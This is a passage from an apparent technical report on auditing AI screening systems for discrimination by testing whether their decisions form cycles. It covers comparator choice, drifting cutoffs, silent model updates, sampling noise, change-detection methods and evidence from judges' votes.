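Deb and Renou also study a weaker assumption, under which the decision-makers agree whether each new piece of evidence is good or bad news but may disagree about how good or bad. They call such evidence "co-monotone". If *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the signals that *i* and *j* receive, the condition is

[*P*(*s*ᵢ | favourable) − *P*(*s*ᵢ | unfavourable)] × [*P*(*s*ⱼ | favourable) − *P*(*s*ⱼ | unfavourable)] ≥ 0.

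Each bracket is positive for good news and negative for bad news, so the product is negative only if one signal is good news and the other is bad. The signals may be private, or both decision-makers may see the same signal and interpret its strength differently. The second case fits two AI systems that read the same file.

The tests still available to the auditor depend on whether the state stays the same. Deb and Renou's Theorem 3 covers a fixed state, as when a committee votes repeatedly on one project. A record then fits the model if and only if it has no *consecutive* cycle, in which one decision-maker switches from yes to no between one decision and the next while the other switches from no to yes. The first must have received bad news and the second good news, which the assumption forbids.

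Cycles between decisions further apart are possible. Suppose both decision-makers have a cutoff of 50% and start from a belief of 30%:

| Decision | *i*'s belief | *i*'s answer | *j*'s belief | *j*'s answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | yes | 40% | no |
| 2 | 20% | no | 30% | no |
| 3 | 30% | no | 60% | yes |

Both receive good news, then bad news, then good news again. Decisions 1 and 3 form a cycle, although the cutoffs are equal and never change.

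The same reasoning proves the other half of the theorem. Without a consecutive cycle, every decision-maker who changes their answer between two decisions changes it in the same direction. One piece of news can therefore move all of their estimates across their cutoffs while moving the others' estimates too little to change their answers. This works for any cutoffs, so the auditor can no longer rank the decision-makers from strict to lenient. Good news might raise the estimate of a lender with a 40% cutoff from 30% to only 35%, and that of a lender with a 60% cutoff from 30% to 70%, so only the lender with the higher cutoff would approve the loan.

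Theorem 4 shows that when the state changes, every possible record fits. The proof assumes that before each case, every system's estimate returns to a base rate below all the cutoffs. The new file then raises every estimate, but only the systems that approve the applicant end up above their cutoffs. Suppose the base rate is 20% and both cutoffs are 50%. One applicant's file raises System A's estimate to 70% and System B's to 40%, and another's raises A's to 40% and B's to 70%. Both files raise both estimates, but the decisions still form a cycle because A approves only the first applicant and B approves only the second.

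Hiring and lending fall under Theorem 4, because whether one applicant would repay is a different fact from whether the next one would. An auditor who drops the assumption that two systems have the same information therefore can't just assume that they respond to evidence in the same direction. Every possible record would be consistent with that weaker assumption, so the test could never reject the model. The auditor needs to assume at least a common ranking.

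Theorem 3 is still useful in an experiment that keeps the state fixed. An auditor could give two systems the same applicant's file in stages, perhaps a CV, then a reference, then a test result, and ask for a decision after each. If the reference changed A's answer from yes to no and B's from no to yes, the auditor would know that A treated it as evidence against the applicant and B treated it as evidence in favour. The auditor would still not know which system has the higher cutoff.

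### How far different models agree about the same applicants

There are reasons to expect some agreement. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that algorithms are often trained on overlapping datasets and receive similar information about candidates, such as résumés and LinkedIn profiles. It adds that humans also make correlated errors, because they share a culture, systematic biases and some of the same information.

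*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly errors correlated among 20 models from five companies, which rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand and subtracted the human rating from each model's rating to get its error, so that two models would not appear similar merely because both were right. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. It was higher when both models were more accurate, but it made little difference whether they came from the same company. The figure may be too high, because any mistake in the human rating enters both models' errors.

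Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got no interview.

Two systems can produce many cycles even when their scores are correlated. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional version of the bell curve) with correlation *r*, the systems rank a fraction arccos(*r*)/π of applicant pairs in opposite orders. That is 27% of pairs at a correlation of 0.65, 14% at 0.9 and 4.5% at 0.99. Such a pair becomes a cycle when each system's cutoff falls between the scores it gives the two applicants.

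Newer training methods seem to make models' choices more alike. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two constructed candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. With the candidates' race, gender and age averaged out, post-training raised the average correlation between two models' choices by 0.377. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

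Part of this convergence is in the models' demographic biases, whose correlation rose by 0.092. After post-training, all ten models were less likely to choose older candidates, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. Two models that penalise older candidates in the same way may produce the same ranking and pass the cycle test.

Other measurements show how often models still disagree:

- *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) compared two models for selective college admissions that were similar in aggregate. They put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. Neither model was systematically more lenient, and they disagreed most in the middle of the range, where admission is least certain. With similar cutoffs there, many disagreements would run in opposite directions.
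- In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés.
- *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studies medical diagnosis, cites a rule that independently trained models disagree about as often as they are wrong. Two models that each err on 20% of cases would then disagree on about 20%.

Disagreement is not always this common. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the predictions of many distinct models that perform equally well may overlap far more than worst-case analysis suggests. An auditor should therefore measure how often the two systems being compared agree. Developers could help by reporting how much equally accurate models conflict on each case, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes.

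### Which comparator to use

**Two vendors' models** are the least likely to share information, because the vendors chose their training data and methods separately. The studies above suggest that such models agree far more than by chance, but not closely enough to rule out cycles. A cycle between them is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor has first checked their rankings.

Two employers that license the same scoring model but set their own cutoffs make a better comparison. If each decides from the score alone, their beliefs are identical. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that served more than one company, and some clients divided the scores into three or five bands instead of two. This arrangement would suit the test well, but very few people in the data had applied to two employers that shared a model.

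**Two versions of one model** usually share much of their training, so similar rankings are more plausible, but further training can still change those rankings. In Bone and colleagues' study, match quality (how well a candidate's job titles, degree and skills fitted the vacancy) explained 9.3% of the variation in choices before post-training and 16.5% after it. Granite 4 showed no age penalty before post-training and a penalty of 10 percentage points after it. Post-training turns a raw model into an assistant, which is a bigger change than most updates, but the results show that an auditor cannot assume an update moved only the cutoff.

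Two systems are most likely to share the same information when they are one model given two different instructions, since everything the model learned in training stays the same. The instructions should differ only in how they weigh the two kinds of mistake. For example, one might tell the model that missing a good candidate is the worse error, and the other that interviewing a weak one is. An instruction to favour experience over grades would be unsuitable because it would change how the model ranks candidates.

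Even an instruction about how to decide may change what a model infers from a file. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same file but ended the prompt with an instruction to decide directly, to reason step by step first, or to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer. Another instruction was as long as the step-by-step one but didn't ask for reasoning, so the researchers could separate the effect of reasoning from that of a longer prompt. An auditor could use the same control.

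Close comparators probably share the same faults. If a model has learned to underestimate women, it may do so under both instructions, and the two sets of decisions will contain no cycle. More distant comparators could expose that fault, but they create more cycles unrelated to discrimination.

When a model is compared with a human, the human must see the same file as the model, with no interview notes or private knowledge of the applicant, and must not see the model's answer. Workplace records rarely meet these conditions. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) compared a language model's labels with 927 values that recruiters had recorded, such as whether a candidate's seniority suited the job. The two matched in 924 cases. But recruiters had given feedback only on selected candidates and features, so the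 result does not show how often recruiters working independently would agree with the model. In all three mismatches, the recruiter recorded a full match on seniority and the model labelled it a partial one, so the record contained no cycle.

If recruiters in a hiring funnel see only applicants the model has recommended, the record can include applicants the model recommended and a recruiter rejected, but never the reverse. The record therefore cannot contain a cycle, and recruiters can never appear more lenient than the model toward any group. The auditor would need recruiters to judge some applicants the model had rejected, without telling them which ones.

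### Where linked decisions can come from

Employers' logs are the most direct source of two systems' decisions on the same applicants. An employer that tries out a new screening system alongside its old one, or replays past applications through an updated model, will have both decisions for each applicant. Vendors may hold more records. The pymetrics data had a unique identifier for each person and covered 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers. But most people applied only once and only about 40% reported their race, so the data may include few people of a given race who were assessed by the same two models.

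The main difficulty is getting access to vendors' data. Bommasani and colleagues had an agreement that barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing their research, but they fear that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that regulators use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, and that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. The workforce reports that large US employers already file are aggregated and anonymous, so they cannot replace these records.

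Litigation can also provide data, since a court may order an employer or vendor to disclose individual decisions and scores. This evidence comes late, and a confidentiality order may prevent anyone else from checking it. The evidence can be used in a cycle test only if two of the systems involved judged the same people.

Many applicants who each applied to several employers could pool their results to supply the table that the test needs. They would have to show that they sent each employer the same application, and find out which system judged it. Volunteers may differ from other applicants, but this matters less than it would when estimating an approval rate. If the model is true of everyone, no selection of applicants can contain a cycle, though a selective sample can miss cycles that exist among applicants as a whole.

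Constructed applications avoid most of these problems if the auditor can submit them to both systems. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, used 186 real job descriptions to generate résumés that could not have been in the models' training data. Bone and colleagues have released all their prompts, and Morla and colleagues provide matched files for hiring, lending and medical triage. However, constructed applications are less realistic than real ones. Bone and colleagues' short profiles, for instance, contain much less than a full CV.

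Existing correspondence audits are of limited use here. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the largest one, in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Generally, no two positions received the same résumé, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés with the same name and certain other features as one applicant. Rejections then looked statistically independent across employers. This does not show that employers rank real applicants independently, because Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing.

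### Order, memory and several candidates at once

Deb and Renou require both decision-makers to receive cases in the same order if they learn from one case to the next. Suppose two applicants, X and Y, describe the same impressive project in the same words. A system that remembers earlier files might accept the first description and flag the second as copied. If System A reads X first and System B reads Y first, A approves only X and B approves only Y. Their decisions then form a cycle even though the systems have identical rules and cutoffs.

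Presenting applications in the same order may not be enough for AI systems with memory. If the memory includes a system's own answers, two systems that disagree about the third applicant will have different information when they assess the fourth. The simplest solution is to start a new session for each application.

Retrieval raises a similar problem because a system may search past applications, company documents or the web before it decides. Two systems that find different documents no longer have the same information, so the auditor would have to give both systems the same documents or turn retrieval off. Morla and colleagues left retrieval out of the first version of their benchmark to keep its effects separate from those of the instructions.

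Some systems receive several candidates in one prompt. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), for example, had a model score freelancers one at a time and then rank them in groups of three, because real recruiters often compare candidates with each other. When a system ranks candidates in a group, the information behind each decision includes the other candidates and their positions in the prompt, which Roy and colleagues found can change the choice. Both systems must therefore receive the same groups in the same order.

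The test is much more sensitive when each system must select a fixed number of applicants. If two systems each select ten applicants from the same pool, any disagreement creates a cycle, because two different lists of equal length must each include someone the other leaves out. The auditor should find out whether the systems had to select a fixed number before treating a cycle as evidence of anything more than different rankings.

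### Checks before running the test

The auditor should first compare the inputs each system received. Two programs may extract different text from the same PDF, or one may drop a date or add a job title from a database. The job description must also match, because it determines what counts as a favourable state. If the auditor cannot obtain the extracted text, submitting plain text removes one source of difference.

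The auditor can then test for memory by submitting the same list of applications twice in its original order and once in reverse, with a new session for each application. Comparing the two runs in the original order shows how much the answers vary on their own. If reversing the list changes noticeably more answers than that, something is carrying over between applications. Roy and colleagues queried each model 20 times per résumé to allow for variation between calls, and a similar number of repeats would make this comparison more reliable.

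The last check is whether the two systems rank applicants similarly within one group, preferably the one the auditor doesn't suspect either system of disfavouring. If the groups were mixed, a system might fail the check because it discriminates, which is what the auditor wants to investigate. Scores are better than yes-or-no answers for this check because they can distinguish between applicants who get the same answer. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones, but the model shortlisted every version.

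With *n* applicants there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the auditor counts how many the two systems rank in opposite order. The auditor can start with constructed résumés, such as those of Castleman and colleagues. In each of their pairs, one candidate has all the relevant qualifications of the other and at least one more, so the right order is clear. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of these pairs, while many of the other models tested were less reliable.

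Two systems could get all of these pairs right and still disagree about harder ones. The auditor should add pairs with a trade-off, such as one programmer who lacks database experience and another who lacks testing experience. Roy and colleagues found that, in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, the effect on the score depended on which required qualification was missing, so two models could easily resolve such a trade-off differently.

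If only yes-or-no answers are available, the auditor can run the cycle test on the one group. A cycle means the two systems are unsuitable for comparison, unless an unstable cutoff explains it. Finding no cycle is informative only if the systems disagreed about a reasonable number of applicants, since two systems that approve nearly everyone could pass even if they rank applicants very differently.

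## Checking that each system's cutoff stays fixed

Two systems that make the same estimate for every case can still produce a cycle if either system's cutoff changes between cases. An auditor who finds a cycle or a reversal has to rule out a changing cutoff before suspecting discrimination.

### What the assumption requires

Let *u*ᵢ(*g*) be decision-maker *i*'s cutoff for group *g*. The stable-cutoff assumption is that *i* approves case *t* from group *g* exactly when the belief *p*ₜ is above *u*ᵢ(*g*). The cutoff may differ by group, which is what the auditor is testing, but it must not depend on the date, the vacancy, the other applicants or anything else that varies between the cases compared.

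Deb and Renou keep the cutoff fixed in their model by assuming that preferences are separable over time, meaning that the payoff from a decision depends only on that decision and that applicant's state, not on earlier decisions. An employer with one interview slot left violates this assumption, because a second good applicant is worth less once the first has taken the slot.

Some movement is harmless. Suppose the cutoffs can vary from case to case, only *i* approves case *s*, and only *j* approves case *t*. Then

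*u*ᵢₛ < *p*ₛ < *u*ⱼₛ and *u*ⱼₜ < *p*ₜ < *u*ᵢₜ.

So *i* had the lower cutoff for *s* and the higher one for *t*. If one system is always stricter than the other, the two cannot produce a cycle, however much their cutoffs move. A record without cycles therefore does not show that the cutoffs were fixed.

An auditor can guard against drift by choosing systems whose cutoffs are far apart, such as 40% and 70%. But only a large difference in how a system treats two groups could then reverse the order, so the test would miss smaller differences.

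### Where a system's cutoff comes from

In a scoring model, two settings play the part of a preference: the score at which approval begins, and the cost that the training process attaches to each kind of error. Suppose a developer trains a credit model with the usual loss function for probabilities, but counts each past borrower who defaulted *a* times and each who repaid *r* times. With enough data, an applicant whose true chance of repaying is *p* gets a score close to

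*p* × *r* / [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *a*].

The score is above 0.5 exactly when *p*, the applicant's chance of repaying, is above *a* / (*a* + *r*), where *a* and *r* are the training weights. With *a* = 9 and *r* = 1, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 90% chance of repaying. If the developer retrains the model with *a* = 4 and *r* = 1, the same score corresponds to only an 80% chance. A vendor could then truthfully report that its score cutoff had stayed at 0.5, even though the chance of repaying it required had dropped by ten percentage points, so the auditor should ask about the training weights too.

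A language model that answers yes or no directly has no explicit cutoff setting. Retraining, instructions the provider adds, changes to the employer's prompt, and chance can each shift its cutoff independently.

### A weekly quota that looks like discrimination

Suppose System A takes the best two applicants each week, and System B takes everyone who scores above 0.60. Both use the same scores.

| Week | Score | System A | System B |
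|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0.70 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.55 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.50 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.40 | no | no |

The applicants who scored 0.70 and 0.55 form a cycle, even though the systems share all their information and neither considers group membership. The cycle appears because A's cutoff moved. It was between 0.70 and 0.80 in the first week and between 0.40 and 0.50 in the second.

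If the first week's applicants were all men and the second week's all women, neither group's cases would contain a cycle. System A would look stricter with men and system B stricter with women, a reversal that normally suggests taste-based discrimination. A milder imbalance between the weeks can have the same effect if the applicants the systems disagree about are mostly men in one week and mostly women in the other.

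You can recognize a quota by a system approving the same number of people in every batch, however strong the batch is. The remedy is to compare only cases from the same batch, where A's cutoff is fixed, and never to add up disagreements from different batches. In this example, all the disagreements within each week point the same way, so the cycle disappears. A quota could not cause a reversal among men and women who competed for the same places in the same week. If every batch contains only one group, you cannot tell a quota from discrimination using the record.

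### Other reasons a cutoff moves

Employers and lenders sometimes change a cutoff, such as when applications surge or credit becomes expensive. The approval rate then changes abruptly for every group on a particular date, and the disagreements with the other system may switch direction at the same time. The auditor should ask when the settings changed and analyse each period separately, as with the weekly batches.

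Cutoffs can also differ between vacancies or loan products, because the consequences of a mistake differ. A lender that requires a 90% chance of repayment for unsecured loans might accept 80% when collateral limits its loss. It is then stricter on unsecured loans and more lenient on secured ones than a lender that requires 85% for both. If men and women tend to apply for different products, the result can look like a reversal. Cycles that vanish when the auditor separates the products or vacancies are a sign of this problem, and comparing cases only within each one fixes it.

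An employer that uses a language model can move the cutoff by editing the prompt, and the recorded decisions may shift abruptly on the day of the edit. The employer should store the full text sent to the model with every application, so that the auditor can analyse the decisions made under each wording separately.

#### Model updates

An update to the model itself is harder for an outsider to notice. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one audit three times over 13 months. In each round, language models read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and through the same access route. The prompts were identical to the byte, and its name referred to a dated version that should not change.

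GPT-4.1's pattern of bias had nevertheless shifted. Measured in standard deviations of the amount invested, the advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and that of a French name over a White American one fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of all nine effects found a significant change (*p* = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. When Facchini ran the model again five weeks later, the results had not detectably changed. One gap in the evidence is that the first round did not record which version the provider reported serving.

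Facchini also found that the same bias can appear in a different decision in newer models. DeepSeek's earlier model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the extra amount given to those from elite universities shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who had studied only the amounts would have concluded that the bias was fading.

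Providers often leave such changes undocumented. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered model names that specify a version, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. The provider's hidden instructions, safety filters and routing may change even under a dated name, and none of the nine companies let outsiders verify what they were being served.

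An update shows up as different answers to identical files on different dates, with some applicants moving up and others down. To reduce the risk, the auditor can request a dated version, record the version name returned with every answer, and collect both systems' decisions within a few days, mixing the groups throughout. Running a downloadable model on the auditor's own computers is safer still. Abraham and Bucknall also found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies each model by a code computed from its contents, so a user can confirm that the model has not changed.

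#### Random sampling

Language models usually choose their words partly by chance. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much. If *d* is the gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", and these are the only possible answers, then

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*)).

When *d* is 0.5, the model outputs yes 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% at 0.1. In the cycle test's terms, the cutoff shifts slightly at random with each query.

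Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. The provider processes each request alongside other users' requests, possibly on different hardware each time, which slightly changes the internal scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these changes and found them negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline applicants are therefore the most exposed to them, and are also the most likely to appear in a cycle.

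*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) notes that models with reasoning switched on accept only the default temperature. When it ran 572 CVs through two such models seven times, up to 18% of the shortlist changed between runs for GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30% for GPT-6 Luna. Part of the instability came from coarse scores, which left many applicants tied at the cutoff.

Different answers to the same file within minutes are a sign of random sampling. If the auditor can repeat queries, they can use the majority answer. When a model says yes to an applicant 70% of the time, a single query has a 30% chance of returning no, but the majority of 21 queries has less than a 3% chance of being no. An employer's records, however, usually contain only one answer per applicant, so the auditor has to allow for chance in the analysis.

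### Resubmitting the same files

An auditor who can submit applications to a system, or persuade the employer to submit them, can distinguish several of these causes by running the same set through the system at the start and end of the audit. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring drift as the share of a fixed set of test cases on which two successive versions decide differently.

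If only the cutoff moved, every changed answer must have changed in the same direction, because a higher cutoff can turn a yes into a no but never the reverse. Changes in both directions form a cycle between the system's earlier and later answers, so either its ranking changed or its answers are partly random.

| Same files, submitted again | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Answers vary within the hour | Random sampling |
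| Answers are steady within the hour, but later change in one direction | A moved cutoff |
| Answers are steady within the hour, but later change in both directions | A model update, or an instruction that changed the criteria |

The set should contain many borderline files, because decisions on clear cases rarely change. A handful of changed decisions is not enough to show which way the cutoff moved. If each change were equally likely to go either way, five would all go the same way about 6% of the time.

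A system can change without changing its yes-or-no answers. In Facchini's audit, GPT-4.1 decided to invest in every founder in both years, so the change showed only in the amounts it invested. The auditor should therefore keep any scores or grades the system gives.

### Detecting that a hosted model has changed

Resubmitting hundreds of CVs every day would be expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper ways to detect a change in a hosted model without submitting any applications.

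The most sensitive tests for changes in a language model use the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send a model the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the highest probabilities. They average the log probabilities for each token and compare the averages from two periods. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, they shuffle the responses between the periods many times and count how often a difference at least as large appears.

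They used the idea to test 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each endpoint was a particular model hosted by a particular provider. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Almost all involved models with published weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The providers did not confirm any of the changes. The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities.

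*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At a temperature of zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these can produce either of the tied tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which one token dominates.

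The researchers submit short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one reply. They sample each of these 50 times as a reference, then later compare a few new samples against it. In laboratory tests with five prompts, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks with this accuracy would cost $2.20 a year. The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a public notice that the host had switched to a different model.

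Other methods compare longer replies:

- *You've Changed* (2025) measures features of the text, such as the proportion of long words, and uses a standard statistical test to check whether their distribution has shifted.
- Model equality testing, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, compares whole replies from a trusted source with replies from the hosted model, character by character or token by token.
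- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) checks a hosted model against a copy that the auditor runs locally. It uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider cannot recognise the test and route it to the right model.

These methods cannot show whether a change affected anyone's application, so an alarm is a reason to resubmit the fixed set of files. The absence of an alarm does not show that a hiring product is unchanged, because its vendor may have rewritten the prompt while keeping the same underlying model. An outsider may not know which model the product uses. Contracts can also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

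### Whether a language model has a cutoff at all

All these checks look for changes in a cutoff, but they do not establish that a language model's decisions follow one. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this in medicine by examining whether one fixed set of weights for the seriousness of each type of error could explain a model's diagnoses.

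The four tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, one prompt asked for the probability of the condition. A separate prompt asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to, so the possible outcomes were a diagnosis, no diagnosis or deferral.

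Yamin and colleagues then estimated three losses for each model: *FP* for diagnosing a healthy patient, *FN* for missing a sick one, and *D* for deferring. They assumed that a model is more likely to choose an action if its expected loss is lower. Only the ratios between the losses can be inferred from decisions, but these ratios determine the cutoffs. If *D* is low enough for deferral to be worthwhile, a model that minimises expected loss diagnoses the condition when its probability is above 1 − *D*/*FP*, rules it out when the probability is below *D*/*FN*, and defers in between. For example, if *FP* is 1, *FN* is 4 and *D* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 50% and 12.5%.

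Their consistency score is the percentage of cases in which the model's actual decision was the one that minimised expected cost.

| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated costs, ordinary prompt | 82.2% | 74.6% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Estimated costs, model's own probability in the prompt | 86.9% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Estimated costs, reference probability in the prompt | 89.8% | 99.2% | 90.6% | 98.8% |
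| Estimated costs, prompt specifies the costs to use | 77.4% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| Costs the model stated for the task | 24.2% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 41.2% |
| Costs the model stated for the individual patient | 28.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 32.4% |

With the ordinary prompt, a fixed cutoff explained between 61% and 82% of decisions. Average consistency ranged by task from 65% for crying infants to 87% for diabetes. Some of this agreement may be easy to achieve, because in some settings the models deferred on nearly every patient, and a model that always gives the same answer fits a fixed cutoff perfectly.

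The remaining decisions do not necessarily mean that the cutoff moved, because the probability a model reports may not be the one its decision is based on. Consistency rose to between 85% and 100% when the prompt included the model's own earlier estimate, which suggests that this mismatch was part of the problem. Random errors in the reported probabilities seem to matter less, since averaging five estimates per patient changed the cost ratios by less than 2%.

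An auditor who copied this design and showed each system a probability before it decides would be testing a more consistent decision-maker than the one the employer uses. Showing the probability also changed the estimated costs and made the models less likely to defer.

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. The models' answers generally overstated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied. For diabetes, the weights GPT-5 with minimal reasoning stated for the two errors matched none of its decisions.

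Telling a model which costs to use worked only partly. The estimated ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. They moved the wrong way most often for DeepSeek-R1, overshot most often for Llama 4 Scout, and landed near the target most often for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

An auditor who compares one model under two instructions about the costs of mistakes still needs the ranking check, because the instructions can change the model's probability estimates as well as its cutoff. Yamin and colleagues used the costs estimated after the instruction and the model's original probabilities to predict how much the instruction would reduce its losses. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual reductions (0.91), so the instructions seem to act mainly on the cutoff. But when the prompt for the probability also mentioned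 costs, Llama 4 Scout's estimates typically shifted by 22 percentage points, compared with 10 between repeats of the same prompt. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the corresponding shifts were 11 and 9 points.

These results suggest that a language model can be treated as having an approximate cutoff for one task and one prompt. The cutoff may change with a different prompt, and it may be too imprecise for a single cycle to count as evidence of discrimination.

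Medical diagnosis also differs from hiring and lending. A patient either has the condition or does not, and the researchers could calculate a reference probability from patient data or a model built by clinicians. Lenders can similarly use repayment records, at least for the loans they approved. Employers rarely agree on what good performance is, and a language model's estimate of it may be less stable than its estimate of the chance of diabetes. The experiment also did not compare demographic groups, so it does not show whether a model's cutoff is equally stable for men and women.

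## Separating discrimination from noise and ordinary disagreement

Two systems that rank applicants alike and keep their cutoffs fixed will still occasionally disagree by chance. Deb and Renou's test doesn't allow for this, since a single cycle rejects the model however many applicants the record covers. An auditor with a large record therefore needs to know how many cycles to expect when there is no discrimination.

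### Why a large record almost always contains a cycle

Suppose Systems A and B are meant to give the same answer to each of 1,000 applications, but each system independently has a 1% chance of flipping any given answer. If the intended answer is no, A alone accepts the applicant when A flips and B does not, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the intended answer is yes, A alone accepts when B flips and A does not, which has the same probability. On average, A alone accepts about ten of the 1,000 applicants, and B alone accepts about ten others.

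The record has no cycle only if at least one of those two counts is zero. The chance that no one is accepted by A alone is (1 − 0.0099)^1000, or 0.000048, and the chance for B is the same. Adding these chances and subtracting the two-in-a-billion chance that both counts are zero gives 0.000096, or about 1 in 10,000.

For *n* applications and an error rate of *e*, the general formula is

chance of no cycle = 2(1 − *q*)^*n* − (1 − 2*q*)^*n*, where *q* = *e*(1 − *e*).

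| Applications | Chance of no cycle, 1% errors | Chance of no cycle, 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99% |
| 300 | 10% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 60% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.01% |

A real difference in strictness does little to prevent a cycle if errors are equally likely on every file. If A's lower cutoff led it to accept 200 of the 1,000 applicants whom B refused, the chance of no cycle would still be only about 1 in 2,900. The difference is more effective when errors fall mainly on borderline applicants, as they do when a language model samples its answers. Because the cutoffs differ, an applicant near one is far from the other, so an accidental flip rarely produces a disagreement in the wrong direction.

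### How often judges form cycles on the same facts

Even careful decision-makers weigh the same facts differently, which adds to the problem of random error. Some of the best evidence comes from courts where several judges vote on each case. *Monotonicity among Judges* (Sigstad, 2026, *American Economic Review*) uses such votes to test monotonicity, the assumption that the stricter of two judges is stricter in every case. A case violates this assumption if, in at least one pair of judges, the generally more lenient judge sided with the prosecution and the generally stricter one with the defendant.

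| Court | Judges on the panel | Cases | Cases with at least one pair out of order | Disagreements between two judges that were out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo Appeal Court | 5 | 1,306 | 35% | 16% |
| Brazilian Superior Court | 5 | 76 | 49% | 20% |
| US Supreme Court | 9 | 1,516 | 42% | 10% |

The rates of 35%, 49% and 42% are shares of only the cases in which the judges disagreed. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?*, Sigstad's own summary of the study, reports violations in up to 50% of such cases. The rates also depend on panel size, since five judges form ten pairs and nine form 36. The last column is a better guide for an auditor comparing two systems.

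Each out-of-order vote forms a cycle with every case in which the same two judges disagreed in their usual order. For example, Judges Castro and Coelho of São Paulo decided 59 cases together. Coelho was stricter in eight (14%), Castro was stricter in two (3%), and they agreed on the rest. Most people would readily call Coelho the stricter judge, but the exact test rejects the model for this pair.

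The judges in each pair considered the same case, and Sigstad's measure does not use the defendant's race or sex. The cycles are therefore not evidence of discrimination, although some could result from it. *When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?* (2020) examines eight bail judges in Philadelphia and gives the type of offence and the defendant's race as likely reasons for such violations.

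Sigstad's summary gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offences but lenient on white-collar crime. But differences between types of crime seem to explain only a small part of the pattern. Across all São Paulo appeals, 20% of the disagreements between the first three judges to vote were out of order. Within eight of the ten most common crimes, the rate was still between 13% and 18%.

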